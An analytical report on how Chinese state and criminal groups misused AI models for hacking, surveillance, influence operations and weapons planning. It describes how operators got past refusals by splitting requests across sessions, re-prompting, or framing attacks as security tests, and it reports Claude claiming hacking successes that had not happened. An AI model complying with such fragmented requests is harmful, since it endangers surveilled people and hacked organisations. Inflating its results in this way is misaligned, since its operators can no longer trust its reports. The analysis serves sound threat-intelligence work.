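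Anthropic estimates, from the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. This figure, the best known in the report, measures autonomy as Claude's share of the activity, so even useless attempts by Claude raise it. The operators still made the most consequential decisions, including whom to attack and what to steal. The figure also doesn't measure how much Claude improved the group's results. A well-funded state group already has skilled hackers, so Claude probably helped mostly with speed and scale.

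Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions among the roughly 30 targets, though it says these gave the group access to major technology companies and government agencies. At one technology company, Claude searched internal databases for proprietary information and sorted what it found.

Claude also made the operators' work harder by reporting successes that hadn't happened. It reported obtaining credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators therefore had to check everything it reported. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The checking also reduces the uplift, because it uses up some of the time the agent saves.

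### The dispute over GTG-1002

Several security researchers doubted the report when it appeared. Some objected that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, such as the network addresses or files used in an attack, which defenders normally use to check their own systems for the same intruder. The researcher Kevin Beaumont said the attackers weren't inventing anything new. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could.

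Others accepted the facts but thought the AI sounded more autonomous than it was. A month after the report, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* wrote that fully autonomous attacks were not yet possible, because attackers still needed special tools, human operators or tricks to get around a model's safeguards. It also quoted Irregular Labs, which tests models' hacking abilities. The company saw "growing evidence" of improvement and noted that models had struggled with basic logic only 18 months earlier.

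Of these objections, Tentler's has held up least well. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the methods of GTG-1002 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and that anyone could download software that reproduced much of the setup. This evidence again comes from Anthropic itself, but outsiders have also examined similar operations directly. In July 2026, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, published an analysis of a Chinese-speaking hacker's agent. The agent had accidentally exposed its own files to the internet, so the researchers could see what it had done. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, from the RSOC, a security centre at UT Austin, says that the operator sent the agent one instruction and left. The agent then picked its own targets by weighing how severe a flaw was against how many people used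 the product.

This agent had more autonomy than Anthropic had reported in GTG-1002, where people chose the targets. It ran on DeepSeek's model in an open-source agent framework, so the operator didn't need an American model. The agent's mistake with its own files shows that a highly autonomous agent isn't necessarily competent.

Beaumont was largely right, and most official accounts now agree with him. CISA says that AI attack frameworks increase the speed of attacks, the number of victims and the number of approaches an attacker can try, but do not change attackers' techniques or the flaws they look for. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts, each describing familiar attacks that had become faster and wider in reach. The uplift is still not small, because many organisations leave known flaws unrepaired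 for weeks and have got away with it because attackers were busy elsewhere. That is less likely to continue when attackers can run many attempts at once.

Operators also found ways to deal with false reports of success. GTG-10007 told its agents to produce evidence for each flaw they claimed to have found, and tested attack code on copies of the product in a lab. GTG-50020, a group of Russian-speaking criminals, retested each finding before accepting it. These checks can run automatically, so invented results are a smaller obstacle than they were in 2025.

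The complaint about evidence still applies to GTG-1002, although Anthropic's 2026 report did include indicators for several other groups. MITRE lists the campaign in its catalogue, but the entry restates Anthropic's account without independent confirmation. The evidence now available gives little reason to doubt that an operation like GTG-1002 was possible in September 2025. But the estimate of 80 to 90%, the handful of successes and the role of the Chinese state still depend on Anthropic's word.

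### GTG-10007's search for unknown flaws

Hackers have traditionally had to buy zero-days or employ the few people who can find them. GTG-10007 used Claude to look for them around the clock. Anthropic calls this kind of setup an "exploit foundry".

The group's main work was research on a major security product that organisations install to detect intruders. The research uncovered several previously unknown flaws that the group confirmed in its own lab. It also led to working exploits for several families of network and security appliances, the devices at the edge of an organisation's network that control what gets in. One flaw in a popular appliance can open the networks of everyone who owns it. The group tried to use exploits against these kinds of appliances at government organisations around the world, though Anthropic does not say that any attempt succeeded.

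To find flaws in an appliance, the group's system loaded a copy of the appliance's software, and an agent reverse-engineered it. The agent then guessed where a flaw might be, wrote code to exploit it and tried the code on a lab copy of the product. If that failed, it revised the code and tried again. The group kept the exploits that worked in a private collection.

One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, but Anthropic doesn't say how many were real. The flaws in the security product are better evidence because the group confirmed them.

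For reconnaissance, and for work inside a network after a break-in, a lead agent divided the job among many other agents that ran in parallel. The system saved its target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions, so the operators could stop and resume a campaign without explaining it to Claude again. The collection agents' sources included US military and government pages that advertise contracts.

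The group targeted about fifty organisations, and Anthropic describes successful intrusions at three of them. The group took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company. It reached a retailer's live systems and showed that it could alter them, and it retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. These breaches are serious for the people whose data was taken, but the zero-day flaws could matter more, because a working one can be used against many victims and the group could sell it or give it to a state.

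GTG-10007 is probably the strongest Chinese case for uplift in depth, because at least two of the operators were still students and were producing work that used to require experienced specialists. But one of them had trained at a security company, and nobody has published an estimate of what the group could have found without Claude or with a Chinese model. In the July 2026 tests by the British and American institutes, Kimi K3 trailed the best American models by more in exploiting browser flaws than in the simulated network attack. American models may therefore offer more advantage in developing exploits than in running a routine intrusion. The tests are only suggestive about GTG-10007, because the group used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus and had no known access to Anthropic's most capable models.

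### Claude Code and DeepSeek in the same operation

The open directory in Hong Kong, described earlier, belonged to a campaign that researchers at the security company Hunt.io found in June 2026. They eventually identified 13 servers, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026). The operators used Claude Code and DeepSeek's V4 Pro to rework exploits, create phishing pages and work out how to get past defences.

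The campaign reached government systems in at least two countries. In Thailand, the operators broke into an administrative system and took employees' data. In Afghanistan, they got into a system for citizens' complaints, exposing credentials and code. They also attacked a chemical manufacturer and a telecommunications company in Taiwan, along with financial companies in Europe, Australia and Asia, and had begun to scout targets in the United States. SC Media rates the operators as intermediate to advanced because they wrote their own exploits and malware. They probably gained mainly speed and scale from the models, as a well-staffed state group would.

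The governments and Taiwanese companies look like intelligence targets. But the operators also stole website administrators' credentials through a payment platform, which is more typical of criminals, though a contractor might do both kinds of hacking.

Hackers who use two developers' models can give a task to one model if the other refuses it. If Anthropic bans their account, they can continue with DeepSeek, whose weights are public, and lose only the difference in quality.

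It is hard to tell from this case how much the American model added. Claude Code is a program that runs a model, and users can configure it to use models from other companies, including DeepSeek. Finding it on a hacker's server therefore doesn't prove that Claude did the work. If the operators went to the trouble of getting access to Claude from China while they had V4 Pro available, they presumably thought Claude was better at something.

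### Artex and the breaches of US agencies

Artex is a free, open-source framework that turns almost any model into a hacking agent. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and Artex's agents turn it into commands and run them. Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer, released it in July or August 2026 (reports disagree) as a tool for organisations to test their own defences. According to the FBI, its misuse had begun by August at the latest.

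Li denied responsibility for crimes committed with Artex and removed the code from GitHub in October. But the FBI found that copies and modified versions were still spreading and that a commercial version was on sale, according to Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (2026). A later count found 8,427 Artex control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November, about 90% of which first appeared after Li removed the code, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments. Humans Still Aim Them* (2026). Some of these panels belong to researchers and companies testing their own systems, so the number is not a count of attackers.

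State-backed groups were among Artex's users. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that used it to speed up their existing work, including Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon from China. US agencies blame Salt Typhoon for breaking into at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024, well before Artex existed. *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (Greig, 2026) reports Microsoft's finding that the tool adds no new techniques but can take an attacker from first scan to lasting, privileged access within minutes. The FBI gave a longer time, under three hours, for some intrusions.

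In one campaign, attackers compromised customers of a cloud backup service run by the software company ConnectWise and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 connected organisations, according to the FBI alert reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Microsoft attributed the attack to Chinese state-backed hackers. Others used Artex to make money, as in the breaches of South Korean banks.

This speed makes attacks easier to detect. By default Artex does not disguise its activity, and it sends a burst of requests that defenders can recognise if they are watching. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Joe Lin, who runs Twenty, an American company that builds offensive hacking tools, as saying that attackers using such tools are "trading off on stealth" and on depth. A spy who wants to read a ministry's email for years has good reason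 to move slowly.

The breaches of American agencies became public in stages. On 24 November, The New York Times reported that intruders had got into a system that the CIA and at least two other intelligence agencies use to analyse public and unclassified information. According to the article, carried by The Straits Times as *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), the people who described the breach did not think classified material was at risk, and they believed the hackers had used Artex. Investigators did not yet know who was responsible, but some early signs, including the use of Artex, pointed to China.

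Artex itself was poor evidence of that. A Chinese engineer wrote it, but by November anyone could download it for free, and both North Korean groups and ordinary criminals were using it.

By 4 December, American officials were more certain, telling The New York Times they were "quite confident" that China-affiliated hackers had broken into the intelligence agencies' system, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). Some officials and experts thought that China-linked hackers had probably also used Artex against the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces nationwide use to share information about suspects. The public accounts do not explain why the officials became more confident, and the officials were anonymous, so outsiders can check even less than in the GTG-1002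 case. The Chinese Embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to questions, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

The FBI was more cautious in its public notice. On 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (FBI, 2026) warned of "largely automated cyberattacks" on government and law enforcement since at least October. (The administration has ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) noted that the bureau did not say which agencies the hackers had hit or who was responsible. A notice meant to help defenders might well leave out the culprit even if the bureau knew, so the omission is only weak evidence against the officials' account.

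The harm is unclear because nobody has said publicly what the hackers took. Even unclassified data can be sensitive, because intelligence agencies buy commercial data that can be very revealing in combination, and a record of what their analysts look at would interest any rival. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said of the FBI breach that such incidents were common and no cause for alarm. He was trying to calm the public after a run of technical failures, including a days-long outage of the NSA's classified network that officials said was not a cyberattack.

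AI's contribution is also uncertain. Officials thought it had probably let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession, which would be a gain in speed and scale. People still choose the targets and supervise Artex's work, according to ThreatRoundup. Chinese hackers were breaking into American government systems long before they had AI agents, so they might have got into these ones without AI, but more slowly.

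### Which model ran Artex?

Which model the hackers used against the CIA's and FBI's systems has not been made public. Artex has no model of its own and sends its requests to whichever one the user connects, which can be Claude, GPT, Grok or a Chinese model such as DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi.

The best available clue is the FBI's analysis of copies of Artex under attackers' control. Chinese models were the most common, and DeepSeek's small Flash models dominated. According to Greig, the FBI's explanation is that these models are capable enough, cost relatively little and show no apparent guardrails when a user presents an attack as a security test. A Chinese model is therefore the likeliest guess for the December cases too, but it is only a guess. The FBI's sample included all kinds of attackers, and a state group targeting intelligence agencies could afford a better model than most criminals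 would pay for.

The preference for DeepSeek Flash suggests that many hackers don't need a frontier model for the kind of attack Artex makes. Artex mostly tries known exploits against unpatched systems, and a cheap model that never refuses may be more useful for this than a stronger one that sometimes does. Finding new flaws, as GTG-10007 did, is harder, and a better model probably helps more there.

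Some Artex users steal access to American models. Amazon found China-linked groups using Artex to search for credentials to AI services. The groups then used the stolen credentials to access the models that ran the next round of searches. If hackers used an American model against the US agencies, its developer may have seen the requests coming from another victim's account.

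## Chinese surveillance, influence and weapons work with American models

Most employees of a security service read news and social media, translate foreign material, keep files on people and write reports for their superiors, rather than break into computers. They rely on programmers to build their databases. Language models can do much of this work. In the Chinese cases that American developers have published, a model usually did it for one person or a small office that would otherwise have needed more staff.

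The most extreme example is a Chinese intelligence unit that covers religious affairs. According to Anthropic, the unit once had many teams of analysts but is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Anthropic does not explain how it knows the unit's earlier size. Developers seldom see what happens to a model's output, so their reports are good evidence of the work the model did but much weaker evidence of the results.

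### Surveillance

In GTG-14010, the most advanced of the surveillance cases, a possible contractor for Chinese state security tried to recruit informants in Syria without knowing Arabic. The operator was interested in Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim people from China's Xinjiang region) who had joined units of the new Syrian army. Beijing considers those units terrorist organisations.

The operator's own software copied messages in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned the messages into structured records in Chinese, matched accounts that seemed to belong to the same person and worked out who knew whom. It identified people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned, and scored candidates on how approachable they seemed.

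Claude then drafted messages in Syrian dialect to people who might have access to the units, and the operator offered them payment for information. Claude translated their replies as they arrived and advised the operator on how to continue. The operator also had Claude play an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the messages for mistakes in dialect, military vocabulary and psychology. Finally, Claude wrote up the results in a form that Anthropic suspects was meant for a case officer, the intelligence officer who manages informants.

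The operator kept up a conversation in a foreign dialect over several days, which would normally have taken a linguist as well as an analyst. Anthropic does not report that anyone agreed to become an informant. The operator also used Claude to find Uyghur businesses in Syria and to plan a campaign against Uyghur journalists abroad that would use bots and mass complaints to social media platforms.

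The religious affairs unit, GTG-14020, did work that required less skill but far more reading. One operator ran four streams of work at once, giving Claude material in several languages and getting back Chinese-language files that followed internal templates. The subjects included Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of Taiwan's Presbyterian Church, Tibetan exiles and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Each template had a place for the person's scandals and for *zhuashou* ("handles"), an official term for anything that gives leverage over someone. The operator also collected birth dates, immigration dates and floor plans of religious buildings.

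Much of this was probably public, and a cardinal expects public attention. But some of the subjects were private citizens, including an instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) points out that the cost of paying an analyst to search for such people protects them more than secrecy does. If one operator can do the work of a team, an agency can afford to keep files on people it would once have ignored.

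GTG-14021 covers three operations in what Chinese officials call "stability maintenance", the suppression of unrest and dissent. A city's cyber police unit used Claude Code to extract posts through a web browser, query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. The unit followed accounts including Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher, which publishes protest footage and censored news from inside China.

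A user at a police academy had Claude name ten private citizens for "control". The control measures included stopping people before they could file petitions against officials, summoning them for coercive talks, and watching their movements and communications. Anthropic does not say whether the police acted on any of this.

The local state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents and human rights groups abroad. It also asked Claude for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for details of venues for Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Anthropic calls this the most serious of the three operations because it looks like scouting before an operation on the ground. The bureau then wrote its procedure into a manual, including a prompt that told Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. A manual like this lets colleagues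 with no particular AI skill repeat the work, even after the manual's author moves to another job.

GTG-14022, probably the work of a contractor, was the most routine case. It used Claude's code-running environment to take in foreign news and social media posts every day, score each item for political sensitivity and produce briefings for officials. The rules for wording included changing "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities" and putting "human rights violations" in scare quotes. Anthropic saw no new abilities in the case and thought it notable only because AI had become part of the bureaucracy's daily work.

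### What Claude refused

Claude refused some of the worst requests. In GTG-14010 it would not help with covert interrogation or create fake personas in large numbers, but it did help with the recruitment messages. In GTG-14021 it refused to process material for a weekly "stability maintenance" report and write it up, but when the user prompted it again, it produced the guidance that named the ten citizens. The third operation in that group may be the one, mentioned earlier, that met no resistance over many sessions. Anthropic mentions no refusals in GTG-14020 or GTG-14022.

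One explanation for these failures is that summarising news and translating posts are ordinary tasks that a journalist or student might also request. That may explain some of the work in GTG-14022, but it is a poor excuse when the user has told the model to serve Chinese state security or asked it to choose people for the police to control.

Software requests are harder to judge because a program that collects social media posts looks similar whoever asks for it. In an Iranian case, Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but often helped build the surveillance tools. Another Iranian user had nine out of ten openly malicious requests refused, then had more success after splitting the work into small pieces across later sessions.

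These cases can't show how often refusals work, because Anthropic would have had little to investigate or publish if Claude had refused an operator's requests from the start.

### Influence operations

OpenAI learned of its largest Chinese influence case when a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked the model to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" (*Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, February 2026). These were covert campaigns to discredit and silence critics of the Chinese Communist Party in China and abroad. The reports mentioned 300 operators in the user's province, similar teams in other provinces, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics.

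OpenAI could not confirm most of these claims, and officials who report on their own work have reason to exaggerate. But OpenAI found online activity that matched some of the claims, including rare hashtags and a website whose logo used a name from the user's prompts.

In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan was to spread negative comments about her, accuse her of far-right leanings, stir up anger over living costs and American tariffs, and send politicians complaints from people posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. Two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a report on an operation that followed much the same plan and had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

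OpenAI found the campaign's memes and hashtag on several platforms, but none of the content seemed to come from its models. The refusal may have weakened the campaign, but it did not prevent it. As far as OpenAI could tell, ChatGPT only edited a progress report for the operation.

The campaign reached very few people. By late November, none of the YouTube videos that OpenAI was tracking had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108. The user said platforms had removed almost 200 of the accounts within days, so OpenAI may have missed some of the more successful posts. By the user's own figures for another effort, fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms (less than 0.3%) got over 300 shares or comments, and an official would have had no reason to understate engagement.

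View counts are a poor measure of the harm to the people targeted, however. The user described operators who posted a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for a living dissident, and others who posed as US immigration officials to warn a critic that their statements had broken the law. They also claimed to have provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but it found that X had restricted his account and that searches for his name brought up impostors. Tactics like these can work without an audience and need little AI. The fake obituary spread in August 2023, when the models were much weaker.

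In a Russian case from the same report, a user generated seven posts with one prompt, and six of them appeared on X under different accounts. One got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views from an account with 827 followers. The same model wrote both posts from the same prompt, so most of the difference in views probably came from the size of each account's following. Chinese operators can write posts easily with AI, but they still have to find people to read them.

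OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two campaigns in which ChatGPT wrote the posts. In one, people who probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients posed as Americans on X. They complained that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills, and linked to genuine news stories about power prices. They used ChatGPT to write comments and make images, and asked it for code to automate social media logins.

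Operators in the other campaign asked for cartoons and comments attacking US tariffs and technology policy, and specified that the cartoons should show President Trump but not Xi Jinping. Their vocabulary resembled that of Chinese public security staff, but OpenAI could not identify their employer. They also asked ChatGPT to design a system to monitor "key persons" on social media. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing and managing the data but not on collecting it. In the data-centre campaign, ChatGPT had refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, the dissident behind the Teacher Li account. The February user and the police unit in GTG-14021 also targeted Li, so several Chinese offices appear to have targeted the same person, either independently or on common instructions.

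OpenAI put the June campaigns in the lowest of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which rates influence operations by how far their content spreads. Most of the posts got little or no response.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in this subject because it needs data centres and because accounts connected to the tariff campaign had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. The campaign repeated a complaint about data centres that Americans were already making, and it had no visible effect on the debate. This evidence does not justify dismissing opposition to data centres as Chinese propaganda, though OpenAI's report could encourage readers to do so. OpenAI itself calls the debate legitimate and says the operation did not appear to have shifted public opinion.

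### Weapons work

Three Chinese cases in Anthropic's report involve conventional weapons. In two of them, Claude again worked mainly as a writer and analyst.

The operator in GTG-17001 was developing a system to protect ships or submarines by intercepting torpedoes. Claude drafted a specification for the fire control system, which determines when and where to fire. The operator wanted a Chinese defence manufacturer to approve the specification so the project could move to certification and testing. Claude also wrote a technical proposal of more than 200 pages, played a hostile expert who criticised each draft, and compared the design with American systems using public information.

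Claude also built parts of the fire control software and wrote a plan for testing it. Anthropic says this shortened development, but it doesn't estimate the time saved or report that anyone built the weapon. A better proposal could help a project win funding, but engineers would still have to develop an interceptor that can hit a torpedo.

GTG-17003 was an intelligence desk whose operator claimed to edit an internal publication and lead a team of three. The operator used Claude to study directed-energy weapons, which damage targets with microwaves or lasers. One of these, a vehicle-mounted microwave weapon for use against drone swarms, had become public only days earlier. The operator tried to identify the device that generated its microwaves and the company that supplied the device. Claude assigned probabilities to the candidates and revised them as it found more information. Other work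 included a 23-page report for leaders on a foreign military's microwave programmes and draft public disclosure requests to the office in charge of one of them.

Anthropic infers "state-grade tradecraft" from the range of databases, the grading of sources and the use of formal methods from Western intelligence agencies. This is a weak argument, because Claude can apply those methods for anyone who asks. Anthropic itself no longer treats sophistication as evidence of state involvement in hacking cases. The operator's description of the intended readers, who included senior Party, military or security officials, is better evidence if it was true.

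GTG-17002 went furthest into military planning. An air force that wants to attack a country first has to jam or destroy the radars and missile batteries that protect it. The operator, a defence researcher, used Claude to build a suite of about 16 software modules for planning this step, and produced 12 versions of it. The software calculated the range of an opponent's radars, estimated how well jamming would work against them and ranked the targets by value and vulnerability. It then assigned jamming flights to the targets over a campaign of several days. It also modelled the areas that American Patriot and THAAD missile defences could cover.

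Midway through the project, the operator changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, an early-warning radar, missile batteries and major air bases. Chinese planners almost certainly already had lists of such targets, so the scenario is mainly useful as evidence of what the software was for.

The accuracy of software like this is limited by its data on the other side's radars and missiles. Claude could supply physics and public figures, but presumably not secret measurements. The PLA may have some of those measurements and could load them into the finished program without showing them to an American company. The operator had already connected the suite to a second model running on an internal network, which would make that easier. Anthropic does not say whether any military unit adopted the software or whether its calculations were accurate.

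Anthropic says that people in its weapons-development cases split their work across many sessions to hide its purpose. It reports no specific refusals in the three Chinese cases, although it blocked many requests from a group in Yemen that was building guided rockets. It has since added classifiers to detect weapons work.

### Llama and DeepSeek in China's military

Chinese military researchers were adapting American open-weight models well before these cases. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes ChatBIT, which researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences built from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. They trained it further on military dialogue so that it could answer questions and analyse public information for intelligence purposes. It scored higher than Vicuna-13B, another Llama-based model, on standard measures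 of translation and summarising. In one example, ChatBITrightly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory, which is public information, while Vicuna got it wrong.

ChatBIT's developers did not say whether it had entered service, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. Meta dismissed the Llama model they used as an "outdated version", and other researchers noted that ChatBIT's developers had only 100,000 military dialogue records for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open source Llama model*. Researchers at AVIC, a state aircraft manufacturer, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar. This raised their system's score by roughly 25–31%, but only in their own simulation. ChatBIT and the AVIC experiment are evidence that serious institutions are interested, but not that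 they have a working military capability.

Meta's licence prohibited military use, but this made no practical difference once the researchers had the weights.

Some Chinese military bodies were also interested in American closed models. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) found a 2024 patent application from the Academy of Military Sciences that discussed using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo interface to help turn news into data for strategic analysis. Another application mentioned Claude among many other models. A shipbuilding research institute asked suppliers for a tool "based on an OpenAI interface", from which Haver infers that it probably wanted OpenAI's technology. The phrase could also describe a tool that uses another developer's model, since many of these accept requests in OpenAI's format.

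Chinese military procurement shifted towards DeepSeek in early 2025. By late May, Haver had counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek in procurement records from the PLA and the defence industry, with some documents counted more than once. The earliest dated from February, weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model. References to other Chinese models were much rarer.

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on thousands of procurement notices. In one from August 2025, a PLA unit sought a DeepSeek system to translate, extract key information, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other notices asked for DeepSeek in a command system for groups of unmanned vehicles, a training range for cyberattacks and a system for propaganda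 and "psychological attack". Much of what Chinese users were asking Claude and ChatGPT to do also appears in these notices.

A procurement request does not prove that a supplier delivered anything or that the product worked. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents naming DeepSeek over six months, on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Reuters could not verify all the tenders it had seen, according to Taipei Times (2025).

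Chinese military researchers also had doubts about DeepSeek's models. Cheung and Lau cite experts at a PLA artillery academy who considered R1 too large for small drones. The experts thought V3 more suitable but weaker at reasoning, and said it sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Other evaluators complained of small test samples and results that were hard to reproduce when the network was under strain. Cheung and Lau say the police mostly use DeepSeek to draft documents and for other basic tasks, but their only source for this is a 2024 book, which predates the wide use of DeepSeek's models.

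Calling these models "Chinese" is also slightly misleading. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* found that the PLA was using language models trained on American chips, and McFaul and Bresnick mention reports that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of American models. The PLA can therefore benefit from American technology without an account with an American company.

### What the American services added

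The best available comparison comes from tests that Anthropic published alongside its September report. The tests cover finding people and writing control software for simulated drones. The table compares Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model in most of the tests, with Anthropic's Opus 5. Anthropic's Mythos models did better at some of the tasks, but access to them is restricted, so Opus 5 is closer to what a user in China might have had access to.

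| Task | Opus 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding someone's home from a week of posts (median error) | 21.7 km | 26.4 km |
| Finding where someone took a photograph (median error) | 181 km | 385 km |
| Photographs placed within 1 km | 18.0% | 16.7% |
| Flights dropping objects within 5 m of a slowly moving target | 76% | 53% |
| Drone strikes on a parked, brightly coloured vehicle | 80% | 15% |
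| Drone strikes on a vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 1.6% |

K3 is close to Opus 5 at finding people from what they write, and about as good at sorting people in simulated protest movements into categories of interest. It matched the best models at linking one person's accounts across platforms, except in the hardest cases. It is far behind at writing code to steer a drone into a target.

Anthropic says it did not measure uplift directly. The social media posts in the account-linking test were artificial, the drones flew only in simulation, and the models worked without a human engineer. Anthropic also uses the results to argue for protecting the American lead in chips, which gives it a reason to stress the danger of Chinese models. But the tests also show that its own models are more dangerous for weapons work than the Chinese ones. K3 came out only in July 2026, after most of the surveillance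 cases had probably started, so the operators' open-weight alternatives were weaker than the table suggests.

The American services probably added little for translation, summaries and official reports. PLA units were already asking for DeepSeek systems to do these jobs, and the February user's colleagues were reportedly trying DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for influence work on their own computers. A Chinese model could probably have written GTG-14022's briefings almost as well as Claude did. GTG-14010 may be an exception, because no published test compares how well models sustain a deception in Syrian dialect.

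The American advantage was probably largest in programming. The researcher in GTG-17002 had a model running on an internal network but still used Claude to build the planning suite. In a similar case from Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a national phone-surveillance system that relied on local models once it was running. The system kept working after Anthropic banned the account. A few months of access to a model that is better at programming can therefore give an agency software that it can still use after losing the account.

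Claude's help to the Chinese researcher more likely gave the PLA speed, or the chance to build a prototype without waiting for a software team, than a capability it couldn't otherwise have had. China's defence institutes employ plenty of programmers, whereas the consultant in Mali was apparently working alone.

It is less obvious why offices used American models for routine work that Chinese models could do. OpenAI found it ironic that people had used American AI to criticise American AI, and said it could not tell why. A local bureau may not have a server that can run a large model, and a contractor's employees may use the chatbot they like best. Chinese developers also train their models to avoid some subjects that these offices monitor, such as the Tiananmen killings of 1989. Someone using an ordinary chatbot could not undo that training, although an agency with a model's weights probably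 could.

The published cases probably make American models look more important to Chinese agencies than they are. An office that runs DeepSeek on its own server will not appear in OpenAI's reports unless one of its staff also uses ChatGPT. The February user did use ChatGPT, and described an influence programme that relied mainly on local models.

The Chinese operators also exposed themselves by using an American service, because they gave a foreign company their target lists, report templates and, in one case, the manual for the whole procedure. Anthropic could then ban them and, where an operation had effects beyond its platform, share what it had learned with other companies and the authorities. An office that moves to a local model after losing its account will be harder for anyone outside China to observe.

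## How the United States government uses the same models

Anthropic counted the targeting software in GTG-17002 as misuse of Claude. If an American officer had asked for help with planning the same kind of air campaign, a contract might well have covered the work. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, listed operational planning and cyber operations among the things US agencies were already doing with Claude. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

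Anthropic's ordinary rules forbid weapons work by any customer, so an American hobbyist who built the same software would also have broken them. The Pentagon worked under different rules that it had negotiated with Anthropic. Until 2024, OpenAI's and Meta's published terms barred all customers, including the Pentagon, from military use.

### How the bans on military work loosened

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses. The company then deleted that phrase but kept its ban on using the models to develop weapons or hurt people. It said it wanted to allow national-security work that fitted its mission, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The change allowed soldiers to use ChatGPT for tasks that the policy permitted.

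Meta instead made an exception for particular customers. In November 2024, days after news reports about ChatBIT, the PLA researchers' Llama-based model, Meta opened Llama to American national-security agencies and their contractors, and soon afterwards to some close allies. The change mainly affected organisations that comply with licence terms, such as American defence companies.

In 2018, after employees protested against its work on drone footage for the Pentagon, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped the promise in February 2025. Two of its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on national security. These changes gave all three companies a large potential customer, so their stated reasons are probably not the whole explanation.

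### Contracts and models for classified work

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, on platforms that Anthropic's partners run. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then cleared it to support Top Secret projects.

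In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's was for two years and covered the use of AI across the department. The $200 million is a ceiling, so it doesn't show how much the Pentagon bought.

Claude Gov had a looser usage policy than commercial Claude. By January 2026, the policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

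Anthropic also sees much less of what these customers do. On the commercial service, its safeguards can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, a monitor gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic can't read the scores or the prompts. Once a model is in place, Anthropic can't change it or shut it down. It can supply a new version, which the cloud company and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it.

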